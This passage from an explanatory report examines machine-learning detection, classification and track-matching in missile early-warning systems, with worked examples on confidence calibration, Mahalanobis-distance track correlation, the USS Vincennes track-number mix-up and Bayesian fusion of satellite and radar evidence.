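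Detection rates depended on the training data. When Fu and colleagues trained on only one dataset, MSHNet found 76.1 per cent of the NUDT-SIRST targets after training on NUAA-SIRST but 71.3 per cent after training on IRSTD-1K. LIG found 78.4 per cent, more than any of the learned detectors, but it also produced more false pixels than any of them. Because the same network behaves differently after different training, a record for source attribution would have to include the training data as well as the network's name.

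Yuan and colleagues tested their own detector, JinSight, on a larger and more varied collection of 11,000 images taken from the ground, the air and space. JinSight first learns to describe infrared scenes in words and to count and locate the targets in them. The developers then remove the language part and train the rest for detection, so an operator would not see the descriptions. JinSight found 73.8 per cent of the targets, compared with 68.1 per cent for the best of 11 earlier detectors, and wrongly marked about 15 pixels per million. Without the language training and a related change to the network, it found 70.3 per cent and wrongly marked 12 pixels per million, so part of the gain in detection came with extra false alarms.

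Researchers on this subject work with very dim targets, and an ICBM's exhaust is extremely bright, so these results don't measure the chance of missing an ICBM. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) gives a calculated example for a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up. The signal from an ICBM plume is about 780,000 times the sensor's noise, so a simple threshold would find it. The body of an SR-71, a fast reconnaissance aircraft, gives a signal only 7.8 times the noise, which is still enough for nearly certain detection under the paper's assumptions.

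But the calculation compares the plume with sensor noise, not with sunlight on clouds, and crews have had far more trouble with false detections than with faint ICBMs. The benchmarks are more informative about false detections. Yuan and colleagues list cloud fragments, storage tanks and reefs among the things that look like targets. The benchmarks are also closer to the newer task of following a dim hypersonic missile after its engine has stopped. Even there, they are an imperfect guide because both experiments scored single images, whereas a warning crew assesses a track built from many.

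### Identifying the missile

Once the system has a track, another program can try to identify the type of missile, which limits how far it can fly and therefore what it could be aimed at. The main clues are how the plume's brightness changes as the stages burn, and how quickly the missile climbs and gains speed. Conventional programs compare these measurements with stored signatures or fit equations of motion to them. According to Dichter, in *Machine Learning for Launch Assessment*, the equations are sensitive to short observation times, and predicting the rest of a flight from physics is too slow for real-time use.

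Dichter built a learned alternative from 122 launches by three rocket manufacturers, using the altitude and speed shown in their public webcasts. The program works as follows:

- It takes a short piece of the new flight, up to 30 seconds long, with one measurement per second.
- It compares the piece with every part of each stored launch. The comparison can stretch or compress time, so that a rocket with a slightly longer burn can still match. The distance between two flights is the average squared difference in altitude and speed along the best alignment.
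- The three closest launches vote on the rocket family and on whether the flight is suborbital, heading for low orbit or going higher. Votes from rare kinds of launch count for more.

With these settings the program was wrong about 12 per cent of the time on each question. It did better on suborbital flights, which are the most like ballistic missiles, identifying 98 per cent of them from a single measurement and all of them after 20 seconds.

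Dichter's seemingly near-perfect result rests on a database with only nine suborbital launches. Dichter ran 100,000 trials, but the suborbital ones all used pieces of those nine flights. A program that failed on one launch in four would still have about one chance in 13 of getting all nine right. Dichter also found that errors were more likely when a launch followed an unusual path, because the database had nothing similar to compare it with, and the same would be true of a new missile.

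One advantage of the design for source attribution is that an operator could ask for the three stored launches behind a result and judge whether the match was reasonable. Many other learned classifiers do not keep such a link. For example, *On the Classification of Intermediate Range Missiles During Launch* (Eckert, 2020) includes a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between classes and reports which side a new flight falls on. With either method, the next stage may receive only the missile type and a score, without the other candidates.

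### Radar echoes, clutter and decoys

A radar divides its echoes into cells by distance and direction. The standard way to detect an object is to compare the power in one cell with the average of its neighbours, so that the detection threshold rises with the background noise. For N neighbouring cells and an acceptable false-alarm probability P, the threshold is N(P^(−1/N) − 1) times the average. With 16 neighbours and a probability of one in a million, an echo must be about 22 times as strong as the average of its neighbours.

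The formula assumes that the background is random noise of even strength. Coastlines, rain and the aurora break this assumption, and near their edges the false alarm rate can be much higher than the formula predicts. A detector trained on recordings of the actual background may pick up weaker echoes. Both methods output a list of detections, and later stages receive no data from the weaker cells.

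The next task is to reject clutter, meaning unwanted echoes. Conventional programs use the Doppler effect, the change in an echo's frequency caused by movement towards or away from the radar. They discard echoes with almost no Doppler shift, so they also discard a missile's echo while it crosses at right angles to the beam. Engineers know about this gap and can allow for it. A learned filter is trained on echoes that people have labelled as target or clutter, and some of those labels will be wrong. *A Robust Learning Framework for Deep-Learning-Based Radar Target Detection* (2026) addresses training with wrong labels. If most labels for a certain kind of faint target are wrong, a filter can learn to reject that kind of target.

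After the engines stop, a missile can release one or more warheads along with empty stages, fragments and decoys. Counting the warheads matters because the assessment includes the size of the attack. Silberman's *Parametric Classification Techniques for Theater Ballistic Missile Defense* describes the conventional method, in which engineers model how each kind of object will look to the sensor and use the models to derive the probability that the classifier will confuse one kind with another.

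The simplest case has one measured feature and equal numbers of warheads and decoys. If the feature follows a bell curve of the same width for both, and the two averages are two standard deviations apart, the classifier will be wrong about 16 per cent of the time. At four standard deviations, the error falls to about 2 per cent. Engineers can calculate these error rates before any missile flies, but the rates are correct only if the enemy's decoys look as the model assumes.

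Many learned classifiers use a high-resolution range profile, which records the strength of the echo from successive slices of an object along the radar's line of sight. The thickness of each slice equals the speed of light divided by twice the pulse's bandwidth, the range of frequencies it contains. The simulations for *P-SER* (2026), a classifier of ships and groups of reflectors, use a bandwidth of 500 megahertz, which gives slices 30 centimetres thick. The profile combines the echoes from everything within a slice into a single number. *MFN Decomposition and Related Metrics for High-Resolution Range Profiles Generative Models* (2026) points out that this preserves features of the target's structure but reduces the information in the data.

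Some systems reduce the radar data much further before classifying it. In *Teaching large language models to see in radar* (2025), the measured profiles, which cover three types of aircraft, have 306 slices each. A hand-written program keeps at most ten peaks from each profile, and a large language model classifies the aircraft from those peaks. If the classification is wrong, the final label doesn't show whether the error came from the learned model or from the hand-written rule that chose the peaks.

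Spin can also help identify a warhead, which may rotate and wobble in a regular way that makes its infrared brightness rise and fall. *Recurrent neural networks for discrimination of exo-atmospheric targets* presents a network that learns from sequences of these brightness changes to distinguish four types of object, including a warhead and a heavy decoy. The researchers generated the motions from mathematical models.

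Much of this radar work may not transfer to warning radars. The Pave Paws radars operate between 420 and 450 megahertz, and even a pulse that used the whole band would produce slices five metres thick. A warhead roughly two metres long could fit inside one slice. Profiles are more useful to the higher-frequency radars of missile defence. *Improving classification of ballistic, non-cooperative radar targets*, a thesis by Tennebø (2022), is somewhat closer to missile tracking. It compares learned classifiers with the defence company Saab's conventional software. The targets are projectiles tracked by weapon-locating radars, so they follow ballistic paths, although much shorter ones than missiles do. Tennebø remarks that strict validation has kept machine learning from being widely adopted in the defence industry, at least publicly.

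### Training for an attack that has never happened

No country has recordings of a large nuclear missile attack, because there has never been one. Developers can use data from test flights, space launches, shorter-range missiles fired in wars and many false detections. Most of that data is secret, so university researchers have even less. In *MIRSat-QL*, Li attributes the scarcity of infrared datasets from space to strict limits on access.

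Researchers fill the gap with partly artificial data. Li combined satellite images with recordings of aircraft made by infrared cameras on the ground. *Infrared Small Target Detection in Satellite Videos* (2024) introduces a dataset, IRSatVideo-LEO, that uses real satellite images as backgrounds but simulates the satellite's motion and the target's appearance, path and brightness. *FeedbackSTS-Det* (2026) describes this dataset and another, with artificial noise, as widely adopted benchmarks; together they contain more than 100,000 images. The supply of data is improving. In September 2026, *Infrared video satellite aerial moving target detection dataset and its evaluation* (Li, Li and colleagues) introduced a dataset of moving aerial targets for infrared video satellites, although an aircraft in flight is still a poor substitute for a missile launch.

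Simulation lets developers create situations that nobody has recorded, such as 200 launches in one minute. But a network trained on simulated data may learn the simulator's errors. If the simulated decoys all wobble a little too regularly, the network may separate them from warheads almost perfectly and then fail on real decoys. Testing it on more data from the same simulator would not reveal the problem. A conventional classifier can depend on the same false assumption, but the assumption is written into its model, where another engineer can question it.

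Even a classifier trained on real data can make errors when conditions change. *MFN Decomposition and Related Metrics for High-Resolution Range Profiles Generative Models* describes a bias in radar profiles recorded in wet weather compared with calm weather. A classifier could easily learn to associate the rain's effect with the targets recorded on wet days.

Some researchers now test for this kind of failure directly. *Robust HRRP Recognition under Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming* (2025) uses profiles of five types of civil aircraft. It uses 15 radar jammer settings for training and ordinary testing, and keeps six others for a separate test. *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification* (2024) examines the effects of small time shifts, which can occur naturally in the field, and of changes designed to fool the network.

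These are sensible tests, but each varies a factor the researchers already know about. A large attack could bring jamming, unfamiliar missiles, hundreds of simultaneous launches and nuclear explosions above the atmosphere, all within a few minutes. A program's peacetime record is weak evidence of how it would perform then. It is better evidence of how the program would handle a single missile from a known launch site, since that would look much like a test flight. Peacetime false alarms are also ordinary events, caused mostly by clouds, sunlight and equipment, and a developer can collect thousands of examples.

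### What a 99 per cent score means

A program can classify events well and still report misleading probabilities. Calibration is how closely a program's stated probabilities match how often it is right. When a well-calibrated program gives events a 70 per cent probability of being launches, about 70 per cent of them are launches.

Calibration depends on how common launches are, and training data often contains a different proportion of launches than real operation does. If only 1 event in 10,000 is a launch, a program that always answers "no launch" will be right 99.99 per cent of the time. Developers may train on equal numbers of launches and non-launches so that a program cannot score well this way.

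*Example – a score of 99 per cent*

A classifier trained on equal numbers of launches and non-launches gives a new event a score of 99 per cent. Assume that it is perfectly calibrated on its training data, so that events with this score included 99 launches for every non-launch. Because the two groups were the same size, the evidence must be 99 times more probable if there is a launch than if there is not. This figure is a likelihood ratio. (In an attack assessment, the comparison is between an attack and no attack.)

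In service, only 1 event in 10,000 is a launch, so the odds of a launch before looking at the evidence are 1 to 9,999. Multiplying these odds by 99 gives 99 to 9,999, so the probability of a launch is 99 ÷ (99 + 9,999), or about 1 per cent.

Counting gives the same result. A million events include 100 launches and 999,900 other events. If the classifier raises an alert for 99 per cent of the launches and 1 per cent of the other events, it will raise 99 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones.

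The next table repeats the calculation for other rates. The third row uses the ratio the Space Force gave for its satellite crews, 1,200 false alarms for every real event.

| How common launches are | Probability of a launch after a score of 99% |
|---|---|
| 1 event in 2, as in training | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,201 | 7.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% |

Anyone who knows how common launches were in training and how common they are in service can easily correct a score. But if the display shows only "launch, high confidence", the officer cannot tell whether the software has made the correction, and the probability that the event is a launch could be 99 per cent or 1 per cent. Marsh's thesis used "high confidence" in another sense, to mean agreement between different families of sensor.

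Showing the score as a number would be of limited help. If 1 in 10,000 events is a launch, this classifier would have to report about 99.9999 per cent for the real probability of a launch to be 99 per cent. A display that rounds to whole numbers would show 99 for an event that is almost certainly harmless and 100 for one that is almost certainly a launch.

The correction can also go out of date when engineers change a program other than the classifier. The Space Force's filter for false tracks is meant to remove 80 per cent of them, which would leave 240 false tracks for every real one instead of 1,200. If nothing else changed, a score of 99 per cent would then mean a 29 per cent probability that the track is real, instead of 7.6 per cent. But the filter would probably remove the easiest cases, leaving false tracks that look more like launches. The classifier's evidence would then be weaker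 than 99 to 1, and its developers would have to measure it again.

An attack is more likely during a crisis, so a correction based on peacetime conditions is then too strong. Commanders are supposed to take the political situation into account, but they need to know whether the software has already done so. If both the software and the commander discount a score because launches are rare, a real warning may look too weak, and if neither does, a false one will look far too strong.

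Developers can measure calibration for launches by testing on a realistic mixture of events. *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* does part of this for fires by scoring its detector on the full test data instead of a balanced sample. It reports average precision, which depends on how well the detector ranks pixels and does not show whether a stated probability is correct. Nobody can measure calibration directly for nuclear attacks, because there are no attacks to count, so any stated probability of an attack rests partly on assumptions.

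### The sensor's name on the message

After all this processing, the report that reaches the warning centre may carry only the name of the sensor.

*Example – one source, three programs*

A ground station sends a message that reads "Source: infrared satellite. Event: launch. Type: ICBM. Confidence: high." The message also gives a time, a place and a direction of flight.

The satellite measured only the brightness of some pixels. A neural network removed the background and marked a few pixels as a target. A hand-written program joined the marks from several images into a track. A second network, trained on test flights and simulations, used the track's shape to produce the missile type and the confidence score. Someone had decided earlier that scores above 95 per cent would appear as "high".

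A message from a radar station can have the same gap. It might list an object's type as "warhead" when the radar measured only echoes and a learned classifier chose the label.

An officer who knows only that the message came from the satellite could check the wrong thing. Asking whether the satellite is working will not reveal that the second network has never been given data on a launch from that region, or that the software was recently updated. Classifiers such as *P-SER* are designed to learn new classes of target after their original training, so two messages sent a month apart under the same source name could come from versions of the program that would label the same echo differently.

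The ground station has most of the missing information when it creates the message. It could record which programs ran, their versions, the original score and the mix of events assumed in calculating it. If it sends only the satellite's name and a label, the next program in the chain will treat a model's classification as if it were a measurement.

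## Matching tracks from satellites and radars

The next program in the chain may have to decide whether a satellite message and a radar message describe the same missile. Dual phenomenology depends on this step, called track correlation. If the program joins the two tracks, the display shows one missile detected by both kinds of sensor; otherwise it shows two missiles with one source each.

A conventional program works in five steps:

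- It predicts every track to a common time, because the sensors rarely report at the same moment.
- It compares the predicted positions, allowing for the uncertainty of each.
- It excludes pairs that are too far apart to be the same object.
- It chooses among the pairings that remain.
- It gives each matched pair one identity, usually a track number, and gives any track without a partner a number of its own.

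Little is public about how warning centres carry out these steps, but civilian researchers publish their methods in detail. *Multi-Observer Vehicle Localization Case Study with Roadside Radar and Connected Vehicle Sensing* (2026) follows much the same order to match radar and laser measurements to vehicle tracks. A measurement that fits no existing track starts a tentative track, which the program confirms after enough further detections.

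Prediction is harder with missiles because minutes can pass between the satellite's last detection and the radar's first. If the satellite track's speed is off by 20 metres per second, the predicted position will be off by almost 5 kilometres after four minutes. The program therefore assigns more uncertainty to a track the further ahead it predicts.

### The statistical distance between two tracks

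A gap of 6 kilometres means little if both tracks are rough and a great deal if both are precise. The usual measure, the squared Mahalanobis distance, divides the squared gap by the combined uncertainty. In one dimension it is

d² = (x₁ − x₂)² ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂²)

where x₁ and x₂ are the estimated positions and σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, the squares of their typical errors. In three dimensions, matrices take the place of the variances. *A Complete Derivation Of The Association Log-Likelihood Distance For Multi-Object Tracking* (2015) notes that engineers often use this form to compare two independent tracks.

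If both tracks belong to the same missile, d² will be below 6.63 in 99 per cent of cases, provided the errors follow bell curves and the stated variances are correct. A program that uses 6.63 as its limit will reject one true pair in a hundred. In an attack with 200 missiles, it would wrongly split about two of them.

*Example – a variance that is too small*

A satellite track and a radar track of the same missile are 6 kilometres apart. Each has a variance of 4 square kilometres, and their errors are independent. The squared distance divided by the sum of the variances is 36 ÷ (4 + 4) = 4.5, which is below the threshold of 6.63, so the program accepts the match.

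Now suppose a learned tracker produced the satellite track and wrongly reported a variance of 1. The positions are the same as before, but the distance is 36 ÷ (1 + 4) = 7.2. The program rejects the match, and the display shows two missiles.

The wrong variance reduces the largest acceptable gap from 7.3 to 5.8 kilometres. Over many pairs, it would raise the share of true matches that the program rejects from 1 per cent to about 4 per cent. If the learned tracker instead reported too large a variance, such as 16, the program would accept an unrelated object 11 kilometres away. In both cases the matching program is working correctly, so an engineer who checked only that program would find no fault.

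Conventional trackers have the same fault. Most use a Kalman filter, which predicts an object's next position and then corrects the prediction with the new measurement, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. *CANMOT* (2026) tested several trackers of this kind for self-driving cars and found that none gave consistent uncertainties. *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026) describes a drone tracker whose stated variances were about six times too small, and warns against using them for matching or fusion. If the variances of both tracks in the one-dimensional test were too small by the same factor, the program would reject about 29 per cent of true pairs.

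Learned filters sometimes estimate their own errors better than conventional ones. *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* (2026) tested both kinds on a set of driving data, where 90 per cent of position errors should have fallen within a calculated range. For a basic learned filter 77 per cent did, compared with 45 per cent for a conventional one, and the two were about equal on velocity. However, *Unscented KalmanNet* (2026) tested a version of the same learned filter that gave no variance, so an engineer would have to supply one before a matching program could use its tracks.

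The formula also assumes that the two errors are independent. If the radar software started its track from the satellite's estimate, the tracks share some error and should lie closer together than the formula predicts, which makes the test too lenient.

### Choosing among the remaining pairings

When missiles fly close together, one satellite track may be within the limit of several radar tracks. Choosing the match with the smallest distance favours imprecise tracks. Suppose a radar track has a variance of 4. A precise satellite track 3 kilometres away, with a variance of 1, has a distance of 9 ÷ 5 = 1.8. An imprecise one 6 kilometres away, with a variance of 32, has a distance of 36 ÷ 36 = 1.0, so it would be chosen. *A Complete Derivation Of The Association Log-Likelihood Distance For Multi-Object Tracking* recommends a likelihood score for this reason. In one dimension, the score adds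 the logarithm of the combined variance to the distance, which gives the precise track a lower total (3.4) than the imprecise one (4.6).

The table gives the distances for a simple case with two satellite tracks, A and B, and two radar tracks, 1 and 2. All four pairs are within the limit of 6.63 and have the same combined uncertainty.

| | Radar track 1 | Radar track 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite track A | 1.0 | 2.0 |
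| Satellite track B | 1.5 | 6.0 |

**Nearest-neighbour assignment** in its simplest form takes the closest pair first. It joins A to 1, which leaves B with 2, for a total of 7.0. The global version compares complete sets of pairs and picks the set with the lowest total, which is A with 2 and B with 1, at 3.5. *ModTrack* (2026), a tracker that combines several camera or sensor views, uses this kind of one-to-one assignment after giving an infinite penalty to any pair that fails the limit.

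**Joint probabilistic data association** calculates the probability of each pairing. If every track has a partner, the probability of a complete pairing is proportional to e^(−total/2). That gives 85 per cent for A with 2 and B with 1, and 15 per cent for the alternative. Engineers designed the method to match new measurements to existing tracks, and it updates each track with a weighted average of the candidate measurements. This accounts for uncertainty about the pairing, but the average can fall between two missiles, where there is no object.

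**Multiple hypothesis tracking** keeps both pairings and waits for more data. Suppose the next reports are 20 times more probable if A belongs with 1. The probability of that pairing then rises from 15 to 78 per cent. The global nearest-neighbour method would already have discarded that pairing.

Draves, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchronous Distributed Multi-Sensor Fusion Over Sensor Track Hypotheses*, describe the main difference between the methods as the number of frames of data they use. The nearest-neighbour and probabilistic methods decide on a single frame, while multiple hypothesis tracking uses several. The drawback of using several is the number of possibilities. Ten satellite tracks and ten radar tracks that are all close together can be paired one-to-one in 3,628,800 ways, and in more if some tracks have no partner. Every practical program has to discard most of these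 within seconds.

### What learned association replaces

A learned program can contribute to one of these steps or take over nearly all of them. *Integrated Detection and Tracking Based on Radar Range-Doppler Feature* (2025) makes a modest change by combining the statistical distance with a measure of how similar two detections' radar features are, then using a conventional assignment method. This helps when two objects are close together but have different echoes. Matching this way is harder between a satellite and a radar, because infrared brightness and radar echoes have no features in common. A program would have to learn which plumes go with which echoes by training on examples in which both sensors observed the same missile.

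Transformer-based trackers replace much more of the conventional tracker. A transformer is a neural network that learns how much each item in its input matters for interpreting every other item. *Causal neural set filtering for online multi-target tracking* (Liu and Dai, 2026) describes two existing designs, MT3 and Track-MT3, which take in a window of recent measurements and produce a set of tracks. The network learns matching and position estimation together. An engineer who wanted to know why it had joined two detections would not find the list of distances, the limit or the set of rejected pairs that a conventional tracker provides.

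Liu and Dai's own tracker, CNSF, keeps more of the conventional structure. It predicts each track with an equation of motion plus learned corrections, and scores each possible match with a statistical distance plus a learned score. It then spreads each track's weight over the possible matches, with each measurement used only once in total. An engineer could in principle record the two parts of the score separately. But the network also supplies one of the variances in the statistical distance, so the distance depends on the network's training too.

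The next table gives results from 150 simulated test runs, 50 at each of three levels of difficulty. The first error score combines position errors with penalties for missed and false targets, and the second also penalises changes of identity. Lower scores are better for both. PMBM is a newer conventional method that also keeps several hypotheses.

| Tracker | Error | Error including identity | Milliseconds per frame |
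|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple hypothesis tracking | 1.585 | 1.676 | 89 |
| PMBM | 1.066 | 1.179 | 81 |
| Track-MT3 (transformer) | 1.093 | 1.443 | 117 |
| CNSF (learned and conventional) | 0.882 | 1.004 | 31 |

CNSF's error was 17 per cent lower than that of PMBM, the best conventional tracker. Liu and Dai helped the conventional trackers by giving them the simulation's true noise and detection rates, but put one of them, multiple hypothesis tracking, at a disadvantage by limiting it to eight hypotheses.

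In the most crowded simulations, CNSF barely beat Track-MT3, scoring 1.65 against 1.68 (lower is better). It estimated positions better but had slightly higher penalties for both missed and false targets, and in an attack assessment, getting the number of missiles right matters more than a small gain in position accuracy. Without the one-to-one rule, the penalty for false targets in the crowded simulations rose from 0.246 to 1.325.

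These targets were points in a flat square, at most 16 at a time, so the results do not show how CNSF would handle missiles. There is also little public evidence of learned tracking in comparable military systems. *Space AI* (2025), a survey, lists Kalman filters and no publicly known use of machine learning for the AN/FPS-85, a large American radar in Florida that tracks objects in orbit.

### False confirmation and extra missiles

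A wrong match can look like the strongest evidence the warning system produces.

*Example – two errors that confirm each other*

Sunlight on a cloud causes satellite software to report a launch. A few minutes later, a radar tracks a piece of space debris that happens to be near where the supposed missile should be by then, so the matching program joins the two tracks. The display shows one missile, with infrared and radar both marked as confirmed, although neither sensor has detected a missile.

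Such coincidences should be rare, but their frequency depends on how close the matching program requires two tracks to be. Suppose there is an average of one unrelated radar track per 10,000 square kilometres, and the program compares positions in two dimensions. If both tracks have a variance of 4 square kilometres in each direction, the 99 per cent limit covers an area of about 230 square kilometres, and the chance that it contains an unrelated track is about 2 per cent. If the variances are 100 square kilometres, the area is about 5,800 square kilometres and the chance is 44 per cent. Comparing height, speed and direction as well would make false matches much rarer. Even so, a match between two imprecise tracks is much weaker evidence than a match between two precise ones, although both are labelled "confirmed".

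A missed match instead makes an attack look larger, as in Marsh's example of one launch displayed in two places. It also makes each missile look less certain, because each track is based on only one kind of sensor. If this happened to half the missiles in an attack of 40, the display would show 60 missiles, only 20 of them confirmed by both kinds of sensor.

Designers can reduce one of these errors by accepting more of the other. Draves and colleagues give each possible grouping of tracks a score that rises by 5 for every sensor track it includes. This bonus makes the program less likely to split one target into two. That is sensible, because the nearest-neighbour tracker in their comparison tended to create duplicates. But in a warning system, a similar bonus would also favour groupings in which several sensors appear to confirm the same target. An officer who treated the number of sensors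 as independent evidence would need to know about the bonus.

### Pairings that disappear from the published track

Once the program has chosen, it may publish a single track with one position, one uncertainty and one number. The information that does not reach the next user includes:

- pairings that passed the limit but scored lower, such as the one with a 15 per cent probability in the example
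- pairs that failed the limit narrowly, such as the one at 7.2 against a limit of 6.63
- the possibility that a track had no true partner
- sensor tracks that the program discarded altogether.

Draves and colleagues simulated a constellation of 108 satellites, ten of which observed a cluster of targets in the atmosphere. Their program uses a form of multiple hypothesis tracking and has no learned component. It limits the number of hypotheses for each unresolved group to 3 + 5N², where N is the current estimated number of targets in the group. That is 8 hypotheses for a single target and 83 for a group of four. The program then publishes the highest-scoring hypothesis, removes the sensor tracks used in it, and repeats the process with the remaining tracks.

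The published tracks had perfect or nearly perfect matches, but they used fewer than 80 per cent of the sensor tracks because the program had discarded those with confused early measurements. It discarded so many of one target's sensor tracks that it no longer had views from two angles, so the target's position later drifted. Someone looking only at the published tracks would have seen the good matches without knowing that more than a fifth of the sensor tracks were missing.

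The program lists the sensor tracks behind every hypothesis, which would help with source attribution. However, a new hypothesis keeps the track number of the one it came from, so the number can stay the same while the contributing sensors change. A list copied from the display a minute ago may therefore be out of date.

CNSF loses the alternatives at every step by averaging the possible matches into one position and widening the uncertainty to reflect their disagreement. Liu and Dai identify this as its main limitation when ambiguity lasts. The next program can determine from the wide uncertainty that the position is doubtful, but not that the doubt is between two particular missiles. Recovering the alternatives would require the original measurements and the score of every match.

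### Track numbers on the USS Vincennes

People on a network use a track number to make sure they are talking about the same object. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that had just left Bandar Abbas in Iran, and killed all 290 people on board. The crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter. In the seven minutes between detection and impact, the airliner's track number changed and its old number came to refer to another aircraft. The ship's Aegis combat system matched tracks using conventional programmed rules, not machine learning.

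Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, reconstructed the events from the ship's data tapes and from witnesses. The official record supports the following points:

- The Vincennes first reported the airliner to other ships as track 4474. The number later became 4131.
- About two minutes before the ship fired, an operator called up track 4474 for five seconds. The number now belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots.
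- Flight 655 was then between 20 and 25 nautical miles away, at 8,400 to 10,000 feet. The tapes show that it climbed continuously until the missiles hit.
- The captain nevertheless received reports that it was descending.

Fogarty also identified a definite matching error, unrelated to the track number. Aircraft carry transponders that answer a radio query with a code, and an operator received a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The operator attributed it to Flight 655, which was sending only a code that civilian aircraft use. Aegis never attached the military code to the airliner's track. The query was still aimed at the area around Bandar Abbas almost 90 seconds after the airliner had left, so the answer could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The code probably came from a different aircraft, but combined with the airliner's radar track, it seemed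 to identify a fighter.

The dispute is about whether the change of number caused the reports of a descent. Captain Will Rogers, who commanded the ship, argued that it contributed. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis, sets out his account. Another American ship, USS Sides, had detected the airliner and numbered it 4131. Aegis identified the two tracks as the same aircraft, adopted 4131 and released 4474 for reuse, all without alerting the operators. The destroyer USS Spruance then happened to assign 4474 to a US Navy A-6 attack aircraft over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, someone typed in the old number and read out the A-6's data, which showed it descending at 459 knots.

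If this account is right, Aegis matched the tracks correctly and the confusion came from the new number. Fogarty instead concluded that no track crossover had occurred on the data link, and that stress may have led crew members to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected. He also thought someone might have read out the range as the altitude.

Dotterway tested Rogers's account by comparing 18 altitudes that crew members recalled with those on the tapes. Seven of the first nine were within 2,000 feet of the true altitude, while the last nine were all about 3,000 to 7,000 feet too low. She concluded that some of the crew had been looking at data for the A-6.

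The pattern fits her conclusion, but it also fits a crew that had begun to expect an attack. The timing is also a problem for her conclusion, because in Fogarty's timeline track 4474 dropped out of the system 40 seconds after the operator called it up. The seven low altitudes that witnesses placed in the final minute were therefore probably not fresh readings of the A-6. Fogarty traced one frequently recalled figure, 7,800 feet, to the airliner as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit. A single earlier reading of the wrong track could still have persuaded the crew that the aircraft was descending.

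In *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, Roberts (1992) compares the explanations and suggests that nobody may ever know which is right. She adds that the investigators were briefed on the track numbers but apparently did not include all of the briefing in their report. *The Vicennes incident*, a later article from the Naval Postgraduate School, calls the mix-up "one possible explanation". In his history *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the director of the US Navy's historical office, presents the mix-up as fact, although his listed sources include the investigation that rejected a track crossover.

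Senior officers also disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that this information alone had led to the decision to fire. General George Crist, who had ordered the investigation, wrote that the last report of a descent may have been pivotal.

Aegis had an identifier that would have avoided the ambiguity, but the operators could not see it. Dotterway explains that the system gave each contact an internal storage number, and that the airliner's number stayed the same from detection to impact.

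## How combining evidence hides where it came from

A program that matches a satellite track to a radar track can show, at best, that both tracks come from one object. The system must still judge how likely the object is to be part of an attack. The standard way to combine evidence on such a question is Bayes' rule, which requires only multiplication. But even in the simplest case, the resulting probability does not show which report it depended on.

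### The odds calculation

The calculation starts with the prior odds, meaning the odds of an attack before any sensor has reported. Each report then has a likelihood ratio, which here compares an attack with no attack. For independent reports the rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × satellite's likelihood ratio × radar's likelihood ratio

The rule requires the two sensors' reports to be independent only in the sense that, given an attack or given no attack, one report does not change the probability of the other. In peacetime, for example, a false satellite report must not make a false radar report more likely. The reports will still tend to occur together overall, because both sensors should report during an attack.

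*Example – two ways to reach 91 per cent*

The prior odds of an attack are 1 to 1,000,000. A satellite report has a likelihood ratio of 10,000 and a radar report has a ratio of 1,000. Multiplying the two gives 10,000,000, so the posterior odds are 10 to 1 and the probability of an attack is 10 ÷ 11, or about 91 per cent.

On another day the satellite's ratio is 1,000,000 and the radar's is 10. Their product is the same, so the result is still 91 per cent.

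The commander now hears that a learned classifier produced the radar report and that the classifier's latest update has a fault, so the report should be discarded. Discarding it lowers the probability to about 1 per cent if the ratios are 10,000 and 1,000, but only to 50 per cent if they are 1,000,000 and 10.

The table adds a day on which the radar provided most of the evidence.

| Satellite's ratio | Radar's ratio | Both reports | Satellite only | Radar only |
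|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 91% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 91% | 50% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 91% | 0.01% | 9% |

No analysis of the 91 per cent can show which row produced it, because different numbers can add up to the same total. In powers of ten, the top row is −6 + 4 + 3 = 1, and the middle row is −6 + 6 + 1 = 1. The prior odds can also differ. If intelligence reports had already raised them to 1 to 1,000, much weaker sensor reports, with a combined ratio of 10,000, would have given the same 91 per cent.

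These inputs are also uncertain. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a summary published by Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, warns that the probabilities may be "fuzzy" because there is so little evidence for estimating them. Odds of 1 to 1,000,000 for each half-hour imply about a 1.7 per cent chance of an attack in a year. An analyst who thought the risk was a tenth of that would get 50 per cent instead of 91 from the same two reports. A likelihood ratio of 1,000,000 is also hard to check, because it implies that a harmless event produces such a report at most once in a million times. Observing a million events would take nearly 13 years at the rate SBIRS crews were handling them, which was nine an hour.

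A sensor that reports nothing can also change the result. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, apply Bayesian reasoning to the days before Pearl Harbor and conclude that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which analysts misinterpreted. In missile warning, suppose a satellite report alone makes an attack 50 per cent probable, but a radar that would have detected 95 per cent of attacks by now has detected nothing. The radar's silence has a likelihood ratio of about 0.05, which reduces the probability to about 5 per cent. A display that listed only the sensors that had reported would leave out the radar and so would not show why the probability fell.

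### When one report influences the other

If the radar and satellite reports are not independent, the radar's likelihood ratio has to account for the satellite report. The ratio is then the probability of the radar report given an attack and the satellite report, divided by the probability of the radar report given no attack and the same satellite report.

*Example – a cue that makes confirmation easier*

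A radar's classifier reports a missile in nearly every attack. When it works alone, it also does so in 1 of every 1,000 cases without an attack, so its likelihood ratio is about 1,000.

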